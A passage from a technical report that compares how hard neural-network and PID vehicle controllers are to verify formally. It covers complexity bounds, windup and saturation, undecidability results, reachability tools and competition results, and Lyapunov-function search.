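Froese and colleagues also claimed that enumeration is "essentially optimal". They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once, where each condition involves at most three variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

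If ETH is true, no algorithm can find a clique of k points in time f(k) · n^o(k), where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The spike construction turns the problem of finding such a clique into one of verifying a network with k inputs (k + 1 if the biases have to be zero). So under ETH, no verifier's running time can have an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of inputs. The exponent for enumeration is proportional to that number, so enumeration can hardly be improved.

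The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026, less than eight weeks after the latest revision of the paper, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation a day later. Each company's models found its result, and both proofs have versions in the theorem prover Lean.

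The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow went through the consequences in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field. The clique bound is among the results on his list that depended on ETH. He also points out that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its implications false. For neural networks, the position is as follows:

| Result | Unproved assumption | After October 2026 |
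|---|---|---|
| Enumeration takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) time | None | Stands |
| No efficient algorithm verifies every network | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No algorithm takes the number of inputs out of the exponent | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| The exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, or of layers | ETH | Unsupported, but not disproved |
| Testing whether a layer is injective takes time exponential in its size | ETH | Unsupported, but not disproved |

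The matching bounds for zonotopes and the Lipschitz constant are no longer supported, for the same reason. Someone could now conceivably find a verifier whose exponent grows like the square root of the number of inputs. The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] doesn't rule this out, because it excludes only an exponent that doesn't grow at all. ETH implies that assumption but can no longer be used to argue for it. The new algorithms do not contradict FPT ≠ W[1] itself.

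OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithms don't speed up verification either. Fortnow's Computational Complexity post explains that the new method doesn't help with problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method that practical 3-SAT solvers use.

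Theorists are already looking for replacements for ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) turns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which the exponent can shrink a little but not from n to a smaller power such as n^0.99. Slightly weaker versions of many of the old bounds hold under this hypothesis. The bound on injectivity should be among them because it has the right form, but the hypothesis does not obviously help with the clique bound, which allows an arbitrary factor f(k).

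Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes another candidate that does. Szeider proposed it for a version of the clique problem on a k × k grid, where one point must be chosen from each row. It says that no algorithm does substantially better than trying all k^k choices. This implies the old clique bound, and through the spike construction it would again make enumeration essentially optimal. But the hypothesis amounts to assuming that one of ETH's consequences still holds, and it is only weeks old, so it is much weaker support than ETH seemed to be.

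None of this affects an engineer with a three-input controller. Enumeration still takes them a minute, as it did before October 2026, so a proof that it could not be improved would have been of no practical use to them.

### Settling the question for one controller

An engineer can find out whether a particular network is too hard to analyse by trying to verify it, but not from general theorems. This requires the final weights, the box of inputs that the vehicle can produce, and a precise specification. The engineer would naturally try a solver or branch-and-bound verifier first. If it returns "unknown" and the network is small, the engineer can count the pieces that lie inside the box, which may be far fewer than the bound. Enumerating all of them then gives a definite answer, although it is uncertain how long this will take.

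If the count is too high, the engineer can train a smaller network, remove a hidden layer or drop an input, and measure how much performance falls. A network that needs a camera image or many hidden layers may still be too hard to verify with any complete method. A supporter of PID would then be right about that network, at least with present tools, and using it with a monitor would be more practical.

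Even when the enumeration succeeds, PID has an advantage, because the engineer has to repeat the enumeration after each retraining. This is a minor burden, since each run takes about a minute. The closed loop is harder to analyse, because the vehicle can move from one piece to another at every step, and no algorithm can decide stability in every case.

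## Whether a PID controller stays easy to verify in a real vehicle

The proofs for the cruise-control car assumed an engine that can deliver any force, a controller that runs continuously and three gains that never change. Real vehicles have force limits, sampled measurements, tables of gains and separate driving modes. Each of these brings the PID loop closer to the kind of system that makes a neural controller hard to analyse, so the simplified example may have made PID look easier to verify than it is in a real vehicle.

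### A force limit and a hill

Suppose the car's engine can deliver at most 2,000 N and cannot push backwards, a limit engineers call saturation. Its PID controller has gains Kp = 500, Ki = 100 and Kd = 100, and a set speed of 20 m/s. The car climbs a 13% slope that pulls it back with 1,250 N. At full force it can hold only 15 m/s, because drag at that speed takes the other 750 N.

The car spends 20 s at that speed with an error of 5 m/s, which adds 100 × 5 × 20 = 10,000 N to the integral term. The term was already 1,000 N, the force that holds 20 m/s on the flat, so it reaches 11,000 N, not counting what it gained while the car was slowing down. This build-up of the integral term is called windup.

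The car reaches its set speed 4.5 s after the road levels out. By then the integral term is about 12,000 N, and it shrinks only while the car is above that speed, so the command stays above 2,000 N for more than 11 s longer. The car peaks at 29.1 m/s, 9 m/s above the set speed, about 17 s after the end of the hill.

A common remedy is to stop accumulating the error while the command is beyond the limit. The car then overshoots by only about half a metre per second. The fix takes a line or two of code, but it gives the controller two modes, one with the integral running and one with it frozen, and the Routh–Hurwitz test covers only the first.

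Sampling causes much less trouble. A computer that updates the command every 0.1 s adds an average delay of about 0.05 s, and the loop with Ki = 100 tolerates up to 2.25 s. The sampled loop is also still linear, so an engineer can check its stability by computing the eigenvalues of one matrix and confirming that they all have a magnitude below 1.

### The limiter as a two-neuron network

With forces in kilonewtons, the engine turns a command u into a force of ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 2). This is the two-neuron network from the verification examples, with a limit of 2 instead of 1. A PID loop with one saturating actuator is therefore a ReLU loop with three linear pieces: no force, the commanded force and full force. In one example in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) similarly add two ReLU neurons to a trained network to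 keep its command between −1 and 1.

The limit also applies to a neural speed controller, where it can cut each of the network's 43,745 possible pieces into three, for a maximum of about 131,000. The PID controller still has far fewer pieces, but the limit makes its loop the same kind of system as the network's, and theorems about ReLU loops might apply to it.

### Korda's undecidability theorem

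The most discouraging of these theorems is in Korda (2022), *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*. It concerns a linear plant under a ReLU network ψ,

x⁺ = Ax + Bψ(x)

where x is the present state and x⁺ the next one. The question is whether the loop is stable and returns to its target from every starting state, not only after a small disturbance. Korda proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every choice of A, B and weights, however long it runs. The hardness results for networks on their own are weaker, since they allow an algorithm that always succeeds but sometimes takes far too long.

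The proof is short because it builds on Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999), *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. Their systems have the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a square matrix and sat cuts off each number at −1 and 1. Korda observed that

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

For x = 3 this gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, for x = 0.5 it gives 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, and for x = −3 it gives −1. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute sat(Dx) with two neurons per state variable. Both neurons use the same row of D as their weights, one with a bias of 1 and the other with a bias of −1. The output layer subtracts the second result from the first and subtracts 1. If A is zero and B is the identity matrix, the network's output is the next state. An algorithm that decided stability for every ReLU loop would also decide it for every saturated linear system,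 which Blondel and colleagues had shown to be impossible.

Their own proof builds a saturated system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They store the machine's tape in the digits of two numbers. Multiplying by a constant shifts the digits, which moves the tape, and combinations of saturations select the instruction that applies. Every motion of the system dies away exactly when the machine halts from every possible starting configuration. Hooper had proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine does this.

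### What the theorem implies for one limiter

Neither Korda's proof nor that of Blondel and colleagues shows that the PID cruise-control loop is hard to analyse, because neither covers a loop with three states and one limiter. In Korda's construction, the plant has no dynamics of its own, and the network sets every state directly through a separate output. In the systems of Blondel and colleagues, every state has its own limiter.

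Verifying neural controllers can be undecidable even with few states. Blondel and colleagues left open whether saturated linear systems are undecidable for some fixed number of states, but they found that three states are enough if the map applies several saturations in succession. A ReLU network with enough hidden layers and an output for each state can reproduce such maps. A PID loop with one limiter can't, because it always has the same three pieces.

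Engineers can still do a lot even where the theorem applies. Near the target no limiter acts, so they can use the eigenvalues to determine whether a saturated linear system recovers from small disturbances. If the system is stable from every starting state, a computer can also confirm this in finite time. It computes the set of states the system can occupy after one step, two steps and so on, and stops once the whole set lies where no limiter acts. If the system is unstable, the computation may run forever. In Korda's experiments, a different test, which can be inconclusive, certified every randomly generated loop that was stable. Korda took this as a sign that worst-case theory may be a poor guide to such loops.

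### The single-neuron result

Detailleur and colleagues report a result that looks more threatening to PID: deciding stability is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron. They cite Korda's paper, whose theorem needs many neurons, and Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1999), *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, which is where the result comes from. The systems in that paper have the form

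x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx)A₁)x

where ν is a function of one number, such as a saturation or the S-shaped curve used in some neural networks.

In the theorem, the neuron's output multiplies the state. In a PID loop on a linear plant, the limited command is added instead, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that loop. It doesn't cover a single ReLU either, because the proof requires ν to level off in both directions. The sentence in Detailleur and colleagues is still correct for the plants they study, whose equations may contain products of states and commands. Some vehicle models contain them too. For example, a car's rate of turn is roughly proportional to its speed times its steering angle, so the steering command multiplies a state when the speed also varies.

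The hard cases are also much larger than a speed controller. Blondel and Tsitsiklis encode a 3-SAT problem in two matrices, and a pattern of signs stored in the state selects one of the matrices at each step. Some pattern makes the state grow forever if all the problem's conditions can hold at once, and otherwise every pattern makes it shrink. A problem with 10 variables and 20 conditions needs a system with 243 state variables.

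### Tests that work with one limiter

The simplest way for an engineer to get a proof for one particular loop is to show that the loop never reaches the limits. Whenever the Lyapunov function V from the earlier matrix equation is below 13.7, the command lies between 0 and 2,000 N. V keeps falling, so a car that starts in this region stays in it and the limiter never acts. But the region is small, extending only to a speed error of about 1 m/s if the engine force and the integral term start at their settled values.

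The circle criterion, a textbook extension of the Nyquist test, covers more because it treats the limiter as a gain that may change from moment to moment. For example, if the command is 3,000 N above the holding force of 1,000 N, the engine adds only 1,000 N, so the gain is one third. To allow for any gain between 1/9 and 1, the Nyquist curve has to stay outside a disc that spans −9 to −1 on the real axis, not just avoid the point −1. The car's curve does, so the loop is provably stable as long as the command stays within 9,000 N of the holding force.

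This guarantee does not cover the car on the hill, because the command reaches 13,500 N. The related Popov criterion also uses the limiter's fixed curve, which means its gain cannot vary arbitrarily. The car passes this test however large the command becomes, so it will return to 20 m/s on a level road from any starting state, even with windup. But it reaches 29.1 m/s on the way, and an engineer who checked only the stability proof would miss this dangerous overshoot.

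These tests are sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a loop that fails one may still be stable. Checking a PID loop with a limiter can therefore be inconclusive, which never happened with the linear loop. Blondel and Tsitsiklis advised engineers to accept tools that certify some systems, reject others and are sometimes inconclusive. The same approach works for neural networks, and Detailleur and colleagues cite versions of the circle and Popov criteria strengthened for ReLU networks.

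One of their own examples, a mass on a spring with a damper, is close to a PID loop. The controller multiplies position and velocity by fixed gains, then smoothly limits the result to between −1 and 1, which amounts to proportional-derivative control with a soft limiter. They build the limiter from two neurons arranged as in Korda's formula, but with a smooth curve in place of ReLU. Their software found a Lyapunov function that proves stability from every starting state.

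In their other example, a limit on the command can make recovery impossible. One state grows by 5% at each step, and the command can change it by at most 0.1 per step. At 2, the state grows by 0.1 per step, so the strongest command can only cancel the growth. Beyond 2, no controller, PID or neural, can bring the state back. A balancing robot with weak motors has the same problem once it leans too far.

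### Gain tables and changing modes

A vehicle may need different gains at different speeds, loads or gears. Engineers often store them in a table, a practice called gain scheduling. They can check each row of the table with the Routh–Hurwitz test, but a loop that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable as the settings change.

Suppose a car's sideways acceleration is −Kp · y − Kd · dy/dt, where y is its distance from the lane centre. With Kd = 0.2, the loop is stable for every fixed positive Kp, but it can become unstable if Kp changes during driving. For example, the controller might use Kp = 4 while the car is heading back to the centre, so that it returns quickly, and Kp = 1 while the car is moving away, so that it steers gently. A car that starts 1 m to the left swings out to 1.6 m on the right, then 2.5 m on the left, and the swings keep growing. The high gain builds up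 sideways speed, and the low gain is too weak to stop the car before it has gone farther out than on the previous swing. With Kd = 1, each swing under the same rule is about a third smaller than the last.

Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed that deciding whether a linear plant is stable is NP-hard when its controller switches between just two sets of gains. This rules out an efficient general test for switching controllers, unless P equals NP. The result allows the controller to have many outputs, so it doesn't prove that a gain table for one throttle command is hard to check.

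Engineers can avoid this difficulty by finding one Lyapunov function that decreases under every setting. For the cruise-control car without its force limit, the V already found decreases for every Kp between about 470 and 930 if the other two gains stay fixed. Kp can then change within that range at any speed and as often as needed. This range is narrower than the one for a constant Kp, where any positive value passes the Routh–Hurwitz test. A different V might allow a wider range. In a paper on switched systems, Mitsch and Platzer combine such Lyapunov arguments with the logic used in theorem provers like KeYmaera X, so that a computer can check the proof.

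A change in Ki can also cause a jolt. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a Ki of 100 N/m and an accumulated error of 10 m, which makes the integral term 1,000 N. If the table then doubles Ki, the command jumps by another 1,000 N even though the car is exactly at its target speed. Controllers avoid this by storing the accumulated force instead of the accumulated error, so a new Ki affects only what they add from then on.

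### Networks that retune the gains

Some designs replace the table with a neural network. *Real-Time Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Tuning Based on Back Propagation (BP) Neural Network* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small three-wheeled vehicle in which a three-layer network sets all three gains of the speed controller at every time step. The network keeps learning while the vehicle drives, because the software adjusts its weights after each command to reduce the squared speed error. The strength of the speed's response to the command is unknown, so the adjustment uses only the direction of the response.

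Zhou and colleagues report that the time to go from 0 to 1 m/s in simulation fell from 0.25 s with fixed gains to 0.065 s with a neural network. The comparison is weak because they chose the fixed gains by hand and set Kd to zero. They also describe testing the fixed gains on a simple first-order lag, but set up the network on a nonlinear plant with a slowly changing coefficient, so the two times may not be comparable.

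Schöning and Pfisterer's advice against changing gains during operation applies especially to this design, because verification requires a fixed function and the network's weights are never final. But the network's output layer keeps each gain between 0 and 1, so an engineer could try to verify the loop without analysing the network, by looking for one Lyapunov function that decreases for every combination of gains in that range. On the cruise-control car, software could apply a safety envelope to the gain instead of the command, keeping a network's Kp between 470 and 930. The existing V would then prove stability whatever the network learned.

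### Cruise control and a powertrain benchmark

Vehicle controllers have also been test cases for verification tools. *Using theorem provers to guarantee closed-loop system properties* (Arechiga, Loos and colleagues, 2012) divides verification into two steps and includes cruise control as one application. Engineers first use a theorem prover to establish conditions under which any controller is safe, working with a generic model that omits most of the controller's details. They then check whether the actual design meets those conditions.

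Because of windup, the second step needs care even for PID. Suppose the controller must command no driving force when the car is more than 4 m/s over its set speed. At 5 m/s over, the proportional term is −2,500 N, but an integral term of 11,000 N outweighs it, and the controller violates the condition. If the software keeps the integral term between 0 and 2,000 N, the condition holds whenever the speed is steady or rising. A static check like this takes one line, provided the engineer includes the integral's limit.

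In 2014, Toyota engineers published a harder problem, a powertrain benchmark whose controller keeps an engine's mixture of air and fuel near a target. The controller combines a proportional-integral loop with an estimate of the fuel needed, and has separate modes for start-up, normal driving, full power and a failed sensor. The first reported verification, in 2015, used the reachability tool C2E2 on a simplified model with a stated set of driver behaviours. The benchmark's central control law is as simple as the one in the cruise-control example, but the engine's nonlinear behaviour and the controller's modes make it difficult to verify.

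### How to measure the remaining advantage

A direct comparison would use the same vehicle model, force limits, sampling rate, specification and verifier for both controllers. The verifier would need to check the PID controller's full production code, including the windup protection, gain table and mode switches. Engineers should measure the range of starting states each proof covers, the computing time, and how often the verifier returns "unknown". They should also retune the PID controller and retrain the network, then record how much of each proof they have to redo.

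The size of the gain table is likely to matter most. A PID controller with five speed bands and one limiter has about 15 linear pieces, compared with up to 131,000 for the 64-neuron network and its limiter. If the PID controller's table covers 20 speeds, 20 loads and 10 gears, the controller has about 12,000 pieces. A small network with few active pieces could be as easy to verify as a PID controller with a table that large. Enlarging the table step by step would show the size at which this happens for a given vehicle.

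## How long a period of driving a proof can cover

The stability proof for a linear PID loop has no time limit. If the matrix equation has a positive solution, the cruise-control car returns to its set speed however long the trip is. Many proofs about neural controllers cover only a few seconds, and a supporter of PID can fairly object that people drive for longer than that. The seriousness of this objection depends on the method of proof. Reachability analysis follows the vehicle step by step and usually gets harder as the period gets longer. A proof that uses a Lyapunov function covers unlimited time, but the software may not find such a function.

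### Following every possible motion at once

Reachability analysis resembles simulation, but it follows sets of states instead of single states. The software starts with a box containing every state the vehicle might start in. It bounds the commands that the network can issue from anywhere in that box, then works out which states the vehicle could reach under those commands before the next update. It encloses all of these states in a new set and repeats the process. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period covered.

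*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a recent version of this loop. The command stays constant between updates, as it does on most real vehicles. Bound propagation encloses the network's output between linear functions of the state. A Taylor model then describes the plant's motion with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. The software guesses this interval, runs it through the equations of motion, and accepts it if the resulting error lies inside it. Otherwise, the software widens the interval and tries again.

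Each enclosure usually also contains some states that the vehicle can't reach. This excess can build up from step to step, as Everett warned.

### How the excess grows

Suppose a network has learned to command 500 N for every m/s of speed error, in addition to the force that holds the set speed, and it updates the command every 0.1 s. If the engine lag and changes in drag are left out, the 1,000 kg car's error e changes at each update to

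e⁺ = e − 0.1 · u/1000 = e − 0.05e = 0.95e

where u = 500e is the command. The error therefore shrinks by 5% per step.

Now suppose the software knows only that e lies between −1 and 1 m/s. It correctly finds that the command lies between −500 and 500 N. If it keeps just these two ranges, it has to allow for a car that is 1 m/s too slow while the network commands 500 N of braking, which would raise the error to 1.05 m/s. The network never does this, but the software has lost the connection between the error and the command. The same thing happens at every later step:

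| Time | Steps | Largest true error (m/s) | Largest error in the enclosure (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 s | 10 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| 2 s | 20 | 0.36 | 2.65 |
| 5 s | 50 | 0.08 | 11.5 |

After five seconds the enclosure is about 150 times too wide. The bounds on the network were exact at every step, so a better network verifier would not have helped.

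It helps to keep the command as a formula in e, so that the two terms partly cancel. Suppose the software can bound the command only to within 20 N of 500e. At each step, this uncertainty adds at most 0.002 m/s of excess and the loop shrinks all earlier excess by 5%, so the total never exceeds 0.04 m/s. A long period is therefore not always harder to cover than a short one, because the excess can level off if the loop is strongly stable and the software tracks how its quantities depend on one another.

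*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that can work in both ways. By default it puts a fresh box around the states at each step, which is fast but discards the connections. If that fails to prove the property, it bounds later states with linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through the motion, while ordinary input splitting divides only the starting box. In two tests with the same number of splits, splitting partway made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume and took 15–25% longer.

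The shape of the enclosure also affects how fast it grows. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it has to be 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns the square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box around the previous one at each turn has a box 16 times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CLIPPER was slower on vehicles that change heading than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes. On a simple model of a car, CLIPPER took 79 s and CORA took 13 s.

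Approximating curved functions adds further excess. Most reachability tools replace such a function with a Taylor polynomial, which is most accurate at the centre of the set. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) instead used Chebyshev polynomials, which are fitted across the whole set. They compared the two on the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, for inputs from −4 to 4. The Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 0.82 at degree 4 and up to 2.1 at degree 8, so the extra terms increase its error. Chebyshev polynomials of the same degrees are wrong by up to 0.031 and 0.0018.

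The choice between a Taylor and a Chebyshev enclosure can decide whether a proof succeeds. Xie and Alanwar simulated an oscillator whose damping changes along a sigmoid. The Taylor enclosure was 2.7 times the size of the Chebyshev one at step 17, 7.8 times at step 20 and 30 times at step 21, and the Taylor proof failed at about that point. The Chebyshev proof lasted for all 100 steps. A larger set makes the polynomial less accurate, which makes the next set larger still, so an enclosure that looks reasonable after three seconds may be useless after four.

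This oscillator contained no trained network, and the improvement on actual neural controllers varied widely. The Chebyshev method could handle a starting set 25–67% wider for sigmoid and tanh networks (tanh is a similar S-shaped function) that steady a cart on a spring by turning a weight. The set was only 5% wider for a cruise controller with a tanh network, and there was no difference for a ReLU controller.

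### Verisig and the sigmoid's differential equation

A hybrid system, such as a car that changes gear, combines continuous motion with jumps between modes. Engineers already had reachability tools for these systems. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to rewrite a neural network as a hybrid system, so that an existing tool could analyse it together with the plant.

Their method works for the sigmoid because its slope depends only on its own value:

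σ′ = σ(1 − σ)

Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs and bias add up to z. Define g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then g starts at σ(0) = 0.5, ends at the neuron's output σ(z), and obeys

dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g)

For z = 2, g starts at 0.5, rises at an initial rate of 0.5 and reaches 0.88 at t = 1. The tool follows this equation to get the neuron's output, so it never has to handle the exponential in the sigmoid's definition.

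Each hidden layer is one mode of the hybrid system, and all the neurons in a layer follow their equations at the same time. At t = 1 the system jumps to the next mode, uses the weights to calculate new values of z, resets every g to 0.5 and restarts the clock. After the last layer, the result goes to the plant as a command. The translation is exact, so any overestimate of the reachable states comes from the reachability tool, here Flow*. The method also works for tanh, whose slope is 1 − tanh². It does not cover ReLU, so the speed controller in the running example would need to be retrained with a smooth function.

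Ivanov and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 337 parameters in total, about as many as the speed controller. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The score is 100 for reaching the top, minus a penalty for large commands.

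The network behaves very differently at the two ends of this range, so Ivanov and colleagues split the range into 13 parts. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them, over periods of up to 112 steps, in about three hours of total computing time. Flow* failed on the part from −0.6 to −0.59. When Ivanov and colleagues simulated the car from −0.6, it reached the top but used too much effort and scored 88, so the failure indicated a real violation.

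They also proved that a simulated quadrotor stays within 0.32 m of its planned path for 30 steps. This took 7.5 hours because the network can output any of eight actions at each step, and the tool has to follow every possible sequence of them. In a separate test on networks alone, computing time grew linearly with the number of layers, while a competing method's grew exponentially.

A proof that covers a limited number of steps is enough for Mountain Car because the task ends when the car reaches the top. The same applies to parking or a single lane change. Holding a speed has no natural end, so a proof that covers 112 steps leaves later steps unverified.

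### What the tools can prove in 2026

An annual competition compares tools for this kind of problem on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) contains the latest results. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, including adaptive cruise control.

The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons and updates every 0.1 s. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the controlled car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. At the start, the controlled car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s and is 79 to 100 m behind a car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The car ahead then brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the controlled car must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 s.

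All four tools proved this. JuliaReach took 0.5 s, CROWN-Reach 2.9 s and CORA 3.2 s. Immrax took 0.1 s, but its proof assumed that the network adjusts its command continuously, so its time isn't directly comparable. That assumption changed the result on a pendulum benchmark, where the controller failed with continuous adjustment but the other three tools proved it safe with periodic updates.

The 5 s limit is a serious restriction because it leaves out most of the braking manoeuvre. According to the benchmark's equations, the car ahead is still travelling at about 23 m/s when the proof ends, and it would need about 16 s to stop. The envelope proof by Prebet and colleagues covers the whole manoeuvre and any number of later ones.

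Other benchmarks in the same competition are harder:

| Task | Time covered | Control steps | Tools that proved it | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 s | 50 | 4 | 0.1–3.2 s |
| Driving a simple car model to a target | 10 s | 50 | 3 | 7–11 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | 50 | 2 | 33 s and 58 min |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | 500 | 1, from a smaller starting set | 227 s |
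| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | 0 | |

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the pole is hard to verify because its controller acts 500 times, and the excess can grow each time. CORA succeeded only after they reduced the starting range of every state to 40% of its original width. The docking task has only 40 steps, too few to explain its result, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the task's curved safety limit. That limit ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time".

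The number of seconds a proof covers means little without the size of its starting set. The simple car model is the closest match to this report's subject because its controller is a three-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, but its proof covers a tiny starting set. If the units are metres, the car's starting position lies within a 5 cm square, and its heading and speed lie in very narrow ranges. Covering a 10 m square would take 40,000 such boxes. At 7 s each, that is more than three days of computing for a single narrow range of headings and speeds. Larger boxes might work in easier parts of the square, and many processors could share the task.

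The way a network is trained can greatly affect how hard it is to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, the competition supplied two networks of the same size. CORA needed 412 s to verify the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 s for the one trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Shen and Chou build on the same idea by penalizing large reachable sets during training.

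The tools can verify almost the same benchmarks as in 2025, although some proofs have become faster. CLIPPER, which was not in the competition, is a larger advance in speed. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, so their proofs don't cover the motion between updates. CLIPPER verified 50 steps of cruise control in 0.5 s, while the four other tools that succeeded took 10 to 111 s. No tool in that comparison could verify the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft either.

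### When a short proof covers unlimited time

A short reachability proof can sometimes be extended indefinitely. In the car example, every error between −1 and 1 m/s becomes an error between −0.95 and 0.95 m/s after one step of 0.1 s. The new error is within the starting range, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the error never exceeds 1 m/s.

The result also holds for hills and gusts that exert a force of up to 500 N. This force changes the speed by up to 0.05 m/s per step, so the largest possible error after one step is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 m/s, which is still within the starting range. The calculation that ignores the connection between the error and the command would not show this, because its range grows to 1.05 m/s at the first step even without a disturbance.

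Most loops take longer to return to the starting box. If a car begins with a speed error and an engine force that makes it worse, the error grows before it shrinks, so the first few enclosures extend outside the starting box. The tool then has to continue until a whole enclosure fits back inside, but the excess in the enclosures may prevent this. The 2026 competition did not test whether tools can do this, because all 12 benchmarks have a fixed end time.

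A box is also a poor shape for this argument. A better region is matched to the way the loop moves, so that every motion starting inside stays inside. A Lyapunov function provides such a region, because if its value starts below a certain level as the vehicle moves, it stays below that level.

### Searching for a Lyapunov function

For a linear loop, solving the matrix equation either gives a Lyapunov function or shows that the loop is unstable. A loop with a ReLU network has no such equation, so Korda instead searches for a Lyapunov function using the network's exact formula.

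The first step is to write each neuron as a set of polynomial conditions. The equation r = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0

The last condition forces r to be either 0 or z, and the other two make it the larger one. Writing these conditions for every neuron describes the whole network exactly.

The software then searches for a function V that is never negative and that falls at every step by at least the sum of the squares of the state variables. V can't fall by more than its starting value in total, so the sum of these squares over a whole trip is limited, however many steps the trip has. The state variables must therefore approach zero. The proof covers unlimited time, though the software has to check only a single step from every possible state.

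To do this, it must show that certain polynomials are never negative. This is difficult in general but obvious for a sum of squares. For example, 2e² − 2ef + f² can't be negative because it equals e² + (e − f)². The software searches for V and a suitable sum of squares at the same time, and it may add multiples of the neuron conditions. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers handle reliably.

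The speed controller with an extra neuron shows how the conditions help. The network commands 500e + 300r, where r = ReLU(e − 2) adds force once the car is more than 2 m/s too slow. With the same simplified car as before,

e⁺ = 0.95e − 0.03r

Try V = e². In one step, V falls by

e² − (0.95e − 0.03r)² = 0.0975e² + 0.057er − 0.0009r²

This would be negative for some combinations of e and r, such as e = −1 and r = 10. But the network can't produce that combination. The neuron's condition r(r − e + 2) = 0 means that er = r² + 2r, and substituting this gives

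0.0975e² + 0.0561r² + 0.114r

The first two terms are squares and r is never negative, so V falls at every step until the error is zero, from any starting error and for a trip of any length. Multiplying V by 10.3 makes it fall by at least e², as Korda's condition requires. The proof covers both linear pieces without treating them separately.

In larger problems, V can also depend on the neurons' outputs. It can then have a different formula in each linear piece of the network, which makes a suitable V more likely to exist.

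### How far the search scales

The 50 states, several hundred neurons and 30 layers in Korda's abstract come from separate tests. The loop with 50 states had only 10 neurons and took 46 s to solve. The one with 500 neurons had 10 states and took 59 s. The 30-layer network had 20 neurons per layer and 10 states, and took 16 s. These times leave out preparing the problem for the solver, which sometimes took longer than solving it. Korda could not certify a loop with 20 states and 500 neurons because this preparation took more than two hours.

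A speed controller with three states and 64 neurons is well within these sizes. Korda's solver took only 1.2 s on a loop with 10 states and 100 neurons. But the loops in these tests were easier than a vehicle, because the plants were random linear systems and the networks had no biases. Without biases, doubling the starting state doubles the whole motion, so a loop that recovers from small disturbances also recovers from large ones. A trained controller normally has biases, so it can behave well near the target but badly far from it.

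The loop may be stable even if the semidefinite program has no solution. A polynomial of higher degree might still work, but it requires a larger program. Korda's undecidability theorem implies that there is no general formula for how high a degree to try. Some stable continuous-time systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

Korda also proved that if a loop has a smooth Lyapunov function that meets slightly stronger conditions, it has a polynomial one on any bounded region. This suggests that searching for a polynomial function is worthwhile for a well-behaved controller, although the theorem doesn't give the degree required.

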